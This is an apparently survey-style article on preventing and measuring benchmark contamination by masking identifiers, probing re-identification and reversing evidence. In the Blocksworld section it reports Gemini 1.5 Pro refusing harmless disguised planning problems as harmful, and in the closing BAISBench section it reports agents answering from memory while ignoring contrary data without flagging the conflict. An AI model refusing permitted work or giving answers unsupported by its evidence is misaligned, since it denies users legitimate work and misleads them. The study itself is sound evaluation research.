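Xie and colleagues score forecasts by their log gain, the natural logarithm of the winner's estimated probability times the number of runners. With 14 runners, giving every horse the same chance scores 0, and giving the eventual winner a 12% chance scores ln(14 × 0.12) ≈ 0.52. The last column below converts each loss in log gain into the corresponding fall in the winner's estimated probability, using a geometric average:

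| Model | Loss in log gain | Fall in the winner's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.011 | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.063 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.072 | 7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.135 | 13% |

Each model had only three runs, and some models vary a lot from run to run. In the benchmark's main experiment, which had a somewhat different setup, the standard deviation between runs was 0.225 for GLM, 0.130 for DeepSeek and 0.039 for Opus, so their losses here could be due to chance. Astra's standard deviation was only 0.008, so its loss is more likely to be real.

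A real loss wouldn't prove that the model had relied on memorized race results. Blinding also keeps it from using general knowledge of racing, such as that a horse's recent finishing positions are likely to matter and that first is better than tenth.

The losses may also be small because an agent can still partly recover whole numbers. Suppose the map is *y* = 20 − 2.7*x*. The finishing positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 17.3, 14.6, 11.9, 9.2 and 6.5. Neighbouring values differ by 2.7, so an agent can divide by 2.7 to restore the spacing of 1, although it still has to find the starting point and direction. Astra used this regular spacing to undo the map.

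Opus recognised finishing positions differently, from the fact that each occurs exactly once in a race, apart from ties. Few other fields have this pattern. An agent could also work out which end of the scale is first place by comparing races of different sizes, because every race has a first place but only races with at least 16 finishers have a 16th.

Rescaling hides decimal measurements better when they lack this regular spacing. Adding a little random noise to whole numbers would break up the spacing, but it would also separate horses that had tied and could change the evidence.

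### Which relations to preserve

The calculation behind the correct answer determines which changes are safe. In the tendon question, multiplying the whole table by 3 leaves the answer unchanged, but multiplying each gene's values by a different random number could make the wrong gene rank highest. Multiplying each company's stock prices by a different factor is safe as long as the answer depends only on percentage returns.

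| Change | What stays | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One code for each name | Which records belong together | The meaning of the name |
| Day numbers for dates | Order and time between events | Year and links to known events |
| Multiplying a column by a positive number | Order, ratios and percentage changes | Units and familiar values |
| Multiplying by a positive number and adding another | Order and correlations | Units, ratios and percentage changes |
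| Multiplying by a negative number | Strength of correlations | Whether a high value was originally high |
| Grouping numbers into ranges | Approximate order | Differences within a range |
| One placeholder for all numbers | Where the text had a number | Its size |

A designer can also replace values with other real ones. In one version of their tables, Silvestri and colleagues swap the categories within each column according to a fixed rule, so that every "married" might become "divorced". Rows that shared a value still do, just as with codes. But the new values look meaningful and are wrong, and a model may rely on them as it may rely on misleading names in source code. Codes are safer for a benchmark unless it aims to test whether an agent follows the data when they contradict its expectations.

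The mapping must cover everything the agent can read, including file names, error messages and later prompts. In JockeyBench's second mode, a model plans what data to collect and separate model calls make the forecasts. The race records show only day numbers, but the planning model gets the real start date of the test period and the real date of each race day after that day is over. Xie and colleagues kept dates out of the forecasting prompts. Searching complete logs for a list of original names and dates would find places the mapping missed.

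Some values that identify a record are also needed for the answer. Cuccarese warns that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, and recommends rescaling such values, grouping them into ranges or removing them. In the ranking experiment, however, the masked table still contained 42.1%, and the model's output included it as a reason for choosing the gene. Removing the column would have deleted legitimate evidence that the gene is a good target. A range such as "above 40%" would keep some of that evidence, but so few genes mutate this often that the range could still reveal the gene.

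## Testing whether an agent can still recognise the source

After masking the names and dates in a dataset, a designer still has to test whether a model can re-identify the data, meaning work out where it came from. A script can count how many records are still unique, which shows whether anyone could identify them in principle. The designer can also give the masked material to a strong model and ask it to name the source.

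### How harmless details add up

Managers often announce upcoming events in an earnings call. Suppose a designer removes the company names from four calls and leaves these details:

| Call | Event | Date | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Financial Analyst Day | 6 May | New York |
| B | Financial Analyst Day | 6 May | Boston |
| C | Financial Analyst Day | 14 May | New York |
| D | Shareholder meeting | 6 May | New York |

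The table contains no company names. Each of call A's three details also appears in two other calls, and each pair of details appears together in one other call. But only call A has all three, so anyone who knows which company held its analyst day in New York on 6 May can identify the call.

A company's name is a direct identifier because it reveals the source by itself. The event, date and city are quasi-identifiers, which reveal the source only in combination. A script that searches for known names won't catch quasi-identifiers.

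Call A is real, and calls B, C and D are invented. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) took the opening of a January 2015 call by the chipmaker AMD and removed the names of the company and its executives. They report that many language models can still identify it from the event, date and city, although most human analysts would struggle. The passage also gives the dates of two investor conferences, so the models may have had more information than those three details.

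Greve and Sablica swap details between similar passages from different companies, so that AMD's analyst day might move to Texas in late March. Each date and city appears as often as before across the collection, but the combination that could reveal the company is gone. They report that this made it significantly harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the companies. The drawback for a benchmark is that the text now contains false statements, and any question that depends on the date or place would need a new answer key.

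### Horse races and a public calendar

A script can find records that are still unique by counting how many others share all of a record's visible values. Xie and colleagues did something similar for JockeyBench, which replaces horses' names with codes and dates with day numbers. The race records still show a code for the racecourse and the day of the race meeting. When the researchers compared these with the Japan Racing Association's public calendar, two race days were enough to work out the test period's real start date. Of the 360 races they checked, 350 were unique within their day and racecourse.

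Anyone with the calendar and the published results could look up nearly every winner. Replacing the horses' names with codes doesn't prevent this, because people can find the race without them.

The JockeyBench agents had no internet access, so they would have needed to remember both the calendar and the results. Xie and colleagues searched the logs of 431 runs for racecourse names, calendar dates and recalled results. The search covered the agents' messages, commands and saved programs, and their written reasoning where it was available. No agent had matched a day number to a date or recalled a result. Racecourse names came up in six runs, but only in general discussion. Four other runs contained dates, but the agents had made them up.

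A log search can find only what an agent wrote down. This matters less in these runs because a saved program made the forecasts without any help from the model. A memorised result could affect a forecast only through the program's code, which anyone can read. In JockeyBench's other mode, the model forecasts each race itself, and nobody has searched those forecasts yet.

### Asking a model to name the source

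The uniqueness count assumes an opponent who knows everything about the original data. A re-identification probe instead measures what real models can do:

1. Save exactly what the agent will see, including the task description and the output of its tools.
2. Give this to the strongest models available and ask them to name the source.
3. Compare their answers with the truth.
4. Subtract the score that guessing would achieve.

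The test should make models guess even when they are unsure. Otherwise a cautious model that recognises the source but replies "unknown" looks the same as one that doesn't recognise it. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that requires a full name in every case, followed by a short explanation and a confidence level. The explanation often reveals which detail the designer should mask next.

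The last step gives the excess recognition:

excess recognition = accuracy − baseline

The baseline is the accuracy of a guesser who doesn't recognise anything, and it is easy to set too low. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave models masked news about large US companies in the S&P 500 index. In each of 400 cases, a model chose between the real company and three others of similar size from the same sector. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. But only companies that are in the news get into such a test, so a guesser can do better by picking the candidate that is in the news most. With randomly chosen alternatives, this strategy alone is right 36% of the time.

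A designer who compared that 36% with 25% would report an 11-percentage-point excess for a guesser who had read nothing. Dehkordi and colleagues therefore chose alternatives with similar amounts of news, which reduced the trick's accuracy to 28%, and used 28% as the baseline.

The excess is smaller than the share of cases a model recognises, because some of the recognised cases would have been lucky guesses anyway. If a model recognises a share *r* of the cases and guesses the rest with accuracy *b*, then

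accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so *r* = excess / (1 − *b*)

With an accuracy of 74% and a baseline of 28%, the excess is 46 points and *r* is 0.46 / 0.72, or about 64%. This calculation assumes that a model either recognises the company or guesses, which is a simplification because a model may also be able to rule out two of the four candidates.

### Share prices and company news

Zhu and colleagues ran a probe on KTD-FIN, their stock-trading benchmark. They saved what three of the benchmark's tools return for a masked stock on a masked date, and did this for 200 combinations of stock and date. Ten models then tried to name the stock, with five guesses allowed, and the date. These are the best results from both studies:

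| Material | What the model had to do | Best model (%) | Baseline (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prices | Name the stock in one guess | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Masked prices | Name the stock in five guesses | 10.2 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| Masked prices | Give the date to within 7 trading days | 16.0 | 1.9 | 14.1 |
| Masked prices | Name the stock in five guesses and give the date | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
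| Masked news | Pick the company from four | 74 | 28 | 46 |

The commercial models that Dehkordi and colleagues tested on the news scored between 62% and 74%, all above the 40% limit the researchers had set in advance. These were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and don't write text or use tools.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because choosing from four companies is much easier than naming one of 300. A model can also rule out some of the four, since a story about new shops can't be about an online retailer. The commercial models would probably have scored lower without a list to choose from. Still, a model that really recognised 64% of the stocks in KTD-FIN would have named at least 64% of them in five guesses, and none came close.

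The gap is probably mainly due to how much identifying information each kind of material still contains. Company names, tickers, people, dates and percentage price moves had been removed from the news, and an independent check found leftover names, tickers or dates in fewer than 0.5% of cases. But the news kept earnings, revenue and forecasts, because they are its substance. A drug approval or the number of shops a chain runs can point to a single company. (This is also a problem for Greve and Sablica, who assume that only combinations of names, dates, places and similar details identify a text.) A table of prices and trading volumes contains no such facts about the company.

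An exact series of daily prices is still likely to be unique, so a search of a price database would find the stock immediately. The price data would therefore count as highly identifiable if measured by uniqueness, but the models could identify hardly any of it, presumably because they have read far more about what companies do than about their daily share prices.

Recognition also depends on the model. Laya, an open-weights decision model, picked the right company in 32% of the news cases. With 400 cases the margin of error is about 4.6 points, so its correct picks may all be due to chance. A designer who tested only Laya would have concluded that the masking worked.

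### How well the stock-price masking worked

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their probe that masking effectively cuts the models off from their memory of the stocks. At first sight, the 10.2% doesn't fit this conclusion very well, since it is seven times the baseline.

But this baseline may be too low, like the 25% in the news test. KTD-FIN leaves the board each stock trades on visible, and all ten models identified it correctly almost every time. A model that didn't recognise a stock could still limit its guesses to that board. If the board had 50 of the 300 stocks, five guesses would include the right one 10% of the time by chance. A baseline that took the board into account would show how much of the 8.8-point excess comes from recognition.

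The models' success at identifying dates is more worrying. GLM-5.1 identified the date to within seven trading days in 16% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 14.7%. Zhu and colleagues emphasise how often a model identified both the stock and the date, which the best model did in only 1.5% of cases. An agent would need both to recall how a particular share moved. But it would need only the date to recall that the whole Chinese market was about to rise, as it did sharply in one of the test periods, and the joint rate doesn't measure that.

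The probe also gives the models less data than a trading agent sees. Each model got the data for one stock on one date, while an agent can follow the same masked stock throughout a test period of up to 548 trading days. A more realistic probe would give the model the complete log of a run, then ask it to identify the stock and the date.

### Masking and testing in a loop

A designer can use the probe both while building a benchmark and after finishing it. VCBench contains 9,000 profiles of people who founded startups, mostly in the US between 2010 and 2018. The task is to predict from a founder's education and career whether their company became a big success, as 9% of the companies did. A model that recognises the founder may recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

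Replacing the companies' names with descriptions did not prevent identification. In an early trial, one profile listed a job at a "consumer genomics unicorn" with an exit (a sale or stock-market listing) worth more than $3 billion, and an earlier one at a startup in digital PCR, a method of counting DNA molecules. OpenAI's o3, with web search, considered several companies, settled on 23andMe and QuantaLife, and looked for somebody who had worked at both. The unusually successful exit made the founder identifiable, and o3 named them in under two minutes.

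Chen, Ternasky and colleagues then repeatedly changed the format of the profiles, asked models to identify the founders, and kept each change only if it made identification harder without removing the information needed for prediction. They grouped the companies' industries into 61 categories with at least ten founders each, and replaced the start and end dates of jobs with rough durations. They also removed any founder whom a model had identified at least twice.

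To measure the effect, they drew 300 successful founders and gave their profiles to two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and DeepSeek-R1 without it:

| Version of the profile | Identified with web search (%) | Identified without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the founder's name hidden | 77.0 | 17.2 |
| Employers and universities also hidden | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| University rankings added as ranges | 15.4 | 2.3 |
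| Exact university rankings added | 12.7 | – |
| Final version, with rough job durations | 15.1 | 1.3 |

Hiding the employers and universities accounted for nearly all of the drop in recognition. The later differences are hard to tell from chance because the margin of error for a single run on 300 profiles is about 4 points at these rates.

Surprisingly, adding the universities' exact rankings didn't make the founders easier to find. This may be because, as their reasoning shows, the models often looked up the current rankings, which no longer matched, and so arrived at the wrong university. The protection depends on that mistake, which a more careful model would avoid by looking up the rankings for the right year.

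VCBench's summary reports a reduction of more than 90% in the risk of identification, but this holds only without web search, where the rate fell by 92%. With web search, it fell by 80%. If the agent works offline, the 1.3% identification rate measured without search is the better guide to what it can recognise. But the rate with search was 15.1%, so about one profile in seven still contains enough to find the person, and a future model that has memorised more about founders might identify them offline. Both models tested date from 2025, and designers should repeat a probe whenever they evaluate a stronger model.

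Small trials also suggested that models identify unsuccessful founders only about a third as often as successful ones. If a profile seems familiar, the founder is probably famous and so probably succeeded. An agent could use this to predict success without remembering the company's history.

### A study recognised from its background

A probe should also include the text around the data. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes in ten BAISBench questions, the models' accuracy without the data files fell close to chance. But the models still answered one question, about a gene in the retina, correctly in 80% of attempts without opening the data.

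Like all the questions, this one came with a short description of the study. The models recognised the study from it and recalled one of its findings, that genes linked to age-related macular degeneration (an eye disease) are active in a type of support cell called Müller glia. They didn't need to know which gene the code stood for. Excluding this question, the Claude models' accuracy on the masked questions without data was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

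In an earlier test, with the real gene names visible, removing the description lowered accuracy without the data only from 83% to 78% across all 18 questions. The description looked almost harmless because the gene names were such a strong cue. Once the names were hidden, the description was the best cue left. Designers should therefore test for recognition again after each round of masking, because a cue that made little difference before may matter now.

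Zhang and Li found this case by asking for the answer instead of the source. A no-data baseline on the masked questions is therefore useful alongside the probe. It can show that a model is answering from memory even if nobody asked where the material came from.

### Recognition and recall can come apart

A model that can't name a source may still use what it has memorised about it. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall a stored fact when asked for it from an unfamiliar direction. Asking which stock a price series belongs to is an unusual direction, because price tables rarely end with the company's name. A model might therefore be able to continue the series from memory without being able to name the company. To test for that, a designer can hide the last few values and ask the model to fill them in, as Bordt and colleagues did with rows of public tables.

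The size of a probe also limits what a negative result can show. If a model identifies none of 200 cases, its true identification rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A rate that low would hardly affect an average score, but it could matter for a benchmark with a few famous cases.

A model that names the source may not remember the answer. Dehkordi and colleagues looked for signs that recognition had helped the commercial models forecast share prices. The models read the news before the market opened and predicted how each share would do. Their predictions correlated weakly (0.074 to 0.077) with the change in price from the previous day's close to the opening, and hardly at all with the change during the rest of the day.

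Three results suggest that memory was not the reason:

- Laya, which barely recognised the companies, showed the same pattern. But its overnight correlation was only 0.037, so recognition could still account for part of the commercial models' advantage.
- Showing the real names hardly helped. For the model that recognised the most companies, the correlation with the whole day's price change was 0.026 with masked news and 0.029 with the names visible. This is weak evidence, because a model that already recognises most of the companies has little to gain from their names.
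- The commercial models did worse in the final test period than in the period before it, and so did the other models with a clear signal. A model that remembered the final period should have held up better.

The lack of correlation after the market opened also suggests that the model did not remember the day's share prices, because a model that did should have predicted that part of the day as well. The model could still have remembered news reports of how a share reacted before the opening, so this evidence is not conclusive either.

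A more direct check is to give the model the real name and date, but no data, and ask for the outcome. If it can't answer, recognising the source would not have helped it much. KTD-FIN's memory-only mode comes close to this check. In that mode, Step-3.5-Flash made a small loss even with real tickers and dates, so identifying the masked stocks would probably not have helped it much.

The clearest test uses events that the models can't have seen. Dehkordi and colleagues have planned one, but not yet run it, using news published from 22 October 2026, after the release of every model in their study. If memory helped the commercial models, their forecasts should worsen more on the new material than those of simpler methods that had no such memory.

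## What a change in score after alteration shows

Once designers have altered a benchmark, they can run the same agent on both versions and compare the scores, but each result has several possible explanations. If the agent solves 60% of the original tasks and 50% of the altered ones, the difference of 10 percentage points is not necessarily the share it had solved from memory. If it solves 60% of both, it may still have memorised some of the tasks.

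### Rival explanations

| Result | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | The agent can no longer recall the answer | Alter newer tasks in the same way |
| Score falls | The old names or numbers helped it understand the task | Alter tasks whose answers it can't have memorised |
| Score falls | The alteration made the task harder in another way, or broke it | Confirm that the evidence is still there and that a known solution still passes |
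| Score falls | Chance | Repeat the runs and calculate a margin of error |
| Score stays the same | The agent had memorised nothing useful | Ask for the answer without the data |
| Score stays the same | The disguise failed, and the agent still recognises the source | Ask it to name the source |
| Score stays the same | It recalls the answer from something that did not change | Ask for the answer without the data, using the altered question |
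| Score stays the same | It remembers the answer but can also work it out | Reverse the evidence |
| Score stays the same | The test was too small to detect a fall | Calculate a margin of error |

Several of these can be true at once. Renaming a repository might stop an agent from recalling a fix, make the code harder to read and break one of the hidden tests, all in the same task.

A model can still recall an answer from other cues after one has been altered. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in the BAISBench question about the retina, and the models answered it from the description of the study. Training on a question can also help a model answer a rewritten version that shares little of its wording. *LogitTrace* (2025) calls this implicit contamination and says it can persist after alterations such as rephrasing, translation and structural changes.

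### Planning problems with different words

To see how much names help when there is no answer to remember, researchers need new tasks whose wording they can change without changing anything else. Planning problems suit this well. In Blocksworld, a classic example, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. The model gets a list of possible actions, with their conditions and effects, and a description of the starting position and goal. A program can generate any number of new problems and check a plan by simulating it.

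Mystery Blocksworld changes the words and keeps everything else. In the version printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a block that sits on another block "craves" it. Suppose block b is on block c, and the goal is to have c on b. This is the same plan in both versions:

| Ordinary words | Disguised words |
|---|---|
| Unstack b from c | Feast b c |
| Put down b | Succumb b |
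| Pick up c | Attack c |
| Stack c on b | Overcome c b |

*PlanBench* (2022) points out that a conventional planning program ignores what the words mean, so it treats the two versions as identical. The benchmark also has a version that uses random strings instead of misleading words.

Early language models did very badly on the disguised problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the ordinary language models, solved 62.6% of them in their usual wording, but all of the ordinary models solved less than 5% of the disguised versions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 97.8% to 52.8%. When the disguise used random strings, it solved 37.3%, but the prompt format had also changed.

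Reliance on the meanings of the words can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the prompt included a dictionary for translating the disguised words back. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* had suggested that models might be relying on these meanings instead of reasoning abstractly. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, saying that answering would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". A refusal lowers the score even if the model could have found the plan.

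These results don't rule out memorised answers either. The 600 problems came from a fixed set that had been in use since 2022, so some models may have trained on the ordinary versions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoided this by generating 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. Some were far larger than the old ones, with up to 477 blocks. For the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string:

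| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −14.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −17.8 |

Every model did worse without the names, although none could have memorised the answers to these problems. GPT-5's fall was slightly larger than the largest that Chen and colleagues measured with SchrodingerRepo (14.4 points), so a fall of that size is possible without memorised answers. However, random strings are a harsher change than SchrodingerRepo's plausible names, so the comparison does not show that lost meaning explains the falls with SchrodingerRepo.

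The disguise also failed in half of the domains. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile and Transport from the structure of the problem alone, and it never identified the other four domains. Corrêa and colleagues warn that earlier training on similar problems may have helped it in the domains it recognised. But the number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition does not seem to have protected its score.

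Gemini 3.1 Pro also used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems, which its score does not show, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. With a lower limit, its score would probably have fallen further.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with an increasing share of the action and condition names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 27 with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three-quarters and 16 with all. It attempted every problem, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose conditions were not met.

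With only 40 problems, the small differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole fall, from 67.5% to 40.0%, to the words being harder to interpret, since the shortest solution to each problem never changed. This is reasonable, but familiar names may also lead a model to use a method it learned in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks. Most benchmark designers would want an agent to have that kind of knowledge, and renaming can make it harder to use.

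### Masked documents newer than the model

Masking can lower a score in the same way when the material is text. Masking the earnings calls that Wu and colleagues studied weakened GPT-4o-mini's predictions of credit downgrades by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation. Because the calls were newer than the model's training data, the drop must come mostly from removing useful information rather than from preventing the model from recalling outcomes.

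The two masking methods removed about the same amount of information, although one hid the companies far better. GPT-4o-mini could name the company in 67% of the transcripts after a program put placeholders in them, but in only 9% after a language model masked them. A designer therefore can't judge how well masking hides the source by how far the score falls, because weak masking can remove as much information as thorough masking.

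Wu and colleagues also checked whether memory had helped on older calls. Let *Y* be 1 if a downgrade followed and 0 otherwise, *S* the model's score, and *P* 1 for calls from before the end of the training data and 0 for later ones. They fitted, along with some other controls,

*Y* = *d*₀ + *d*₁*S* + *d*₂*P* + *d*₃(*S* × *P*)

Here *d*₁ measures how well the score predicts downgrades for newer calls, and *d*₃ measures how much better it predicts them for older calls. If the model remembered some of the older downgrades, *d*₃ should be positive. This assumes that the calls were equally informative in both periods.

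For the unmasked text, *d*₃ was −0.005, half a percentage point in the opposite direction from what memory would produce. Some of the older calls were followed by downgrades after the training data ended, which the model couldn't have remembered. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with downgrades within three months instead of twelve, and again found no sign of memory.

The twelve-month test was not very sensitive, though. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points, so the test could have missed a memory effect of 2 points, which is more than the 1.2 to 1.4 points by which masking lowered scores.

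### Subtracting the fall on newer tasks

Benchmark designers can use newer tasks in a similar way. They alter old tasks and post-cutoff tasks by the same method, then subtract one fall from the other:

memory effect = (original score − altered score on old tasks) − (original score − altered score on post-cutoff tasks)

Suppose altering the tasks lowers an agent's score from 60% to 48% on 500 old tasks and from 40% to 35% on 100 new ones. The agent can't have memorised the answers to the new tasks, so the 5-point fall there is an estimate of the harm done by the alteration itself. Subtracting it from the 12-point fall on the old tasks leaves 7 points as an estimate of how much memorisation had raised the score.

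This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The model has seen neither the new tasks nor the code or data they use.
- Apart from its effect on memory, the alteration does equal harm to old and new tasks. This might not be true if the old tasks come from larger repositories, for example.
- The alteration really stops the agent from recalling the old answers. If it stops only half of the recall, the estimate will be too low.
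- The agent has the same scaffold, time and action limits in all four conditions.

"Equal harm" is also ambiguous when the starting scores differ, because it can mean losing the same number of points or the same share of successes. On the new tasks, the agent lost 5 of its 40 points, or one-eighth of its successes. If the alteration also removed one-eighth of its successes on the old tasks, that would account for 7.5 points of the drop there, leaving only 4.5 to attribute to memory. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing new tasks that are about as difficult as the old ones.

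Chance matters more here than in a simple comparison, because each of the two falls has its own margin of error. Suppose that after alteration the agent fails 85 old tasks it had solved and solves 25 it had failed, while on the new tasks these counts are 10 and 5. The estimated memory effect would be 7 points with a margin of error of about 8.5, so the true effect could be zero. With 500 new tasks and the same proportions, the margin would be about 5 points. Few studies have that many new tasks, because post-cutoff tasks are expensive to produce.

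Chen and colleagues used newer tasks as a control for SchrodingerRepo. They took 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of coding issues, that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. With all four levels of alteration, the model solved 17.27% of them, exactly as many as before. Its score on SWE-bench Verified had fallen by 11.2 points, so the formula gives

memory effect = 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points

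Chen and colleagues conclude that the alterations don't make tasks intrinsically harder to solve. The identical scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified, it lost about 24% of its successes. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, or about 4 percentage points. If five tasks had changed from solved to unsolved and five from unsolved to solved, the margin of error would be 5.6 points. The control could therefore have missed a proportional loss as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified.

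The cost of the runs is better evidence, because every task contributes to it whether or not the agent solves it:

| GPT-5.4-mini, all four levels | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra actions | +76% | +8% |
| Extra input tokens | +255% | +22% |
| Extra output tokens | +86% | +16% |

The alterations made the agent work somewhat harder on new tasks, so they add some difficulty of their own. But they made it work much harder on old tasks, which suggests that it normally relies on knowing the projects. The extra work was also greater in older and more widely used repositories. These figures can't distinguish knowing where things are in Django from remembering how somebody fixed a particular bug, though. Chen and colleagues ran the control with only one model, so nobody knows whether the others would have kept their scores on newer tasks.

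### Old code in new repositories

The control also assumes that new tasks contain nothing the model has memorised. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found that this isn't always true. They were developing a way to tell whether a model had trained on a repository, using only the text it produces. The method gives the model the beginning of a snippet that occurs several times in the repository and checks whether it supplies the next word, which must be rare in other repositories and hard to guess from the context.

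As a simplified example, if a model that had never seen the repository would guess 10% of these words correctly, it would have only about a 0.3% chance of getting 12 or more out of 50 right. Such a result would be strong evidence that the model has seen the code before.

They tried the method on three open models, using a known training set that ended in September 2023. They also added 100 Python and 100 Java repositories created after that date. The method should have flagged none of these as training data, but it flagged some. In 90.3% of the false alarms, the repository contained code copied from older projects. One repository reused a template for business applications, so the models could supply unusual names such as `AuthorizationScope`.

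The 90.3% is a share of the false alarms, so it doesn't mean that most new repositories consist of old code. But a repository's creation date doesn't guarantee that its contents are new. An issue's date guarantees even less, since an issue filed in Django this year mostly concerns code from earlier years. If a model has memorised some of the code in the new tasks, altering them will also interfere with its memory. Subtracting the control will then remove part of the effect being measured, so the estimate will be too low.

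Wu, He and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization without altering the tasks. They identified old tasks whose project was likely to be in the model's training data and still contained the fix at the training cutoff. Without these tasks, the success rates of the ten best entries on two leaderboards fell by more than 20% in relative terms on tasks of medium difficulty. The loss shrank from 40% for entries from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Newer models may depend less on memorization, or they may solve most of the tasks in both groups. The groups may also differ in difficulty, since developers had removed or rewritten some of the fixes in the remaining tasks.

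### An early test that found no fall

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the first disguise tests run on an agent. The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent gets a competition's description and data, builds a model, and wins a medal if its result would have earned one in the original competition.

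Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text that wasn't strictly necessary. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions (standard error 0.6 points) and in 8.4% with the rewritten ones (standard error 1.0 points). They concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on their results, but did not rule out subtler effects.

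The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 points, so the margin of error is about 2.3. The true fall could therefore have been as large as 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the medals. A fall would have had to be about 3.3 points, or nearly 40% of the medals, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment does rule out the possibility that GPT-4o won most of its medals by recognising the description and repeating a memorised solution.

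The rewriting may also have failed to hide which competitions the tasks came from. Chan and colleagues describe no change to the data files, and nobody asked the model to name the competitions from the rewritten material. In early experiments, the base version of GPT-4 continued the Titanic competition's data when given its first few rows, so a data file alone can be a strong cue.

Chan and colleagues also measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability it assigned to the words of the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's results. This makes a large effect less likely, but GPT-4o was a weak agent, and a stronger one might have made better use of a partly remembered strategy. They did not run the disguise test on o1-preview, which performed better and won medals in 16.9%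 of attempts.

### Reversing the evidence

Comparing scores can't detect memory in an agent that remembers the answer and can also work it out, because the agent will answer both versions of the task correctly either way. Zhang and Li therefore edited the data so that it supported a different answer from the remembered one.

They made two such versions of the files for each of their 18 BAISBench questions. One removed the evidence, for example by deleting a gene, and the other reversed it so that the data supported a different option. As with their other edits, they checked every file by recalculating the deciding statistic, which they had chosen in advance.

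For the tendon question, six combinations of model and scaffold produced 16 runs on each version:

| Version of the file | Answer the data support | Answers in the 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 PECAM1, but 3 runs also reported that the data didn't support an answer |
| Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 5 PAX7, 11 PECAM1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the missing evidence and followed the swap in all three of its runs. Two runs of GPT-5.6-Terra followed the swap but did not report a problem when PECAM1 was missing. They could have chosen PECAM1 by elimination, because the other three options are well-known markers of other cell types. The remaining 11 runs answered PECAM1 every time, as an agent relying on memory would.

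Zhang and Li combine these results in a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. It counts a correct answer only if the agent also meets two conditions:

- When the evidence is missing, it changes its answer or reports that the data can't decide the question.
- When the evidence points to another option, it chooses that option.

Only the three Haiku runs meet both, so evidence-grounded accuracy on this question is 3 out of 16, or 19%, while ordinary accuracy is 100%. On the swapped file, the benchmark's own scoring gives full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the data and no marks to the five that followed the data.

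Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents had an accuracy of 95% and an evidence-grounded accuracy of 41%. Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%, while Haiku, the least accurate model at 87%, scored 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence was missing but didn't say that anything was wrong.

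Some of the gap between 95% and 41% comes from elimination and some from the multiple-choice format, which offered no correct option once the evidence was gone, so the gap does not measure memorisation. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never with intact data.

An agent can also have good reason to distrust reversed data. In one run, Sonnet found that RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It decided that the data were probably mislabelled and answered "rods". A biologist might well do the same, but in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Edits that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells, changed the answer only slightly more often (67% of runs,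 against 61% overall).

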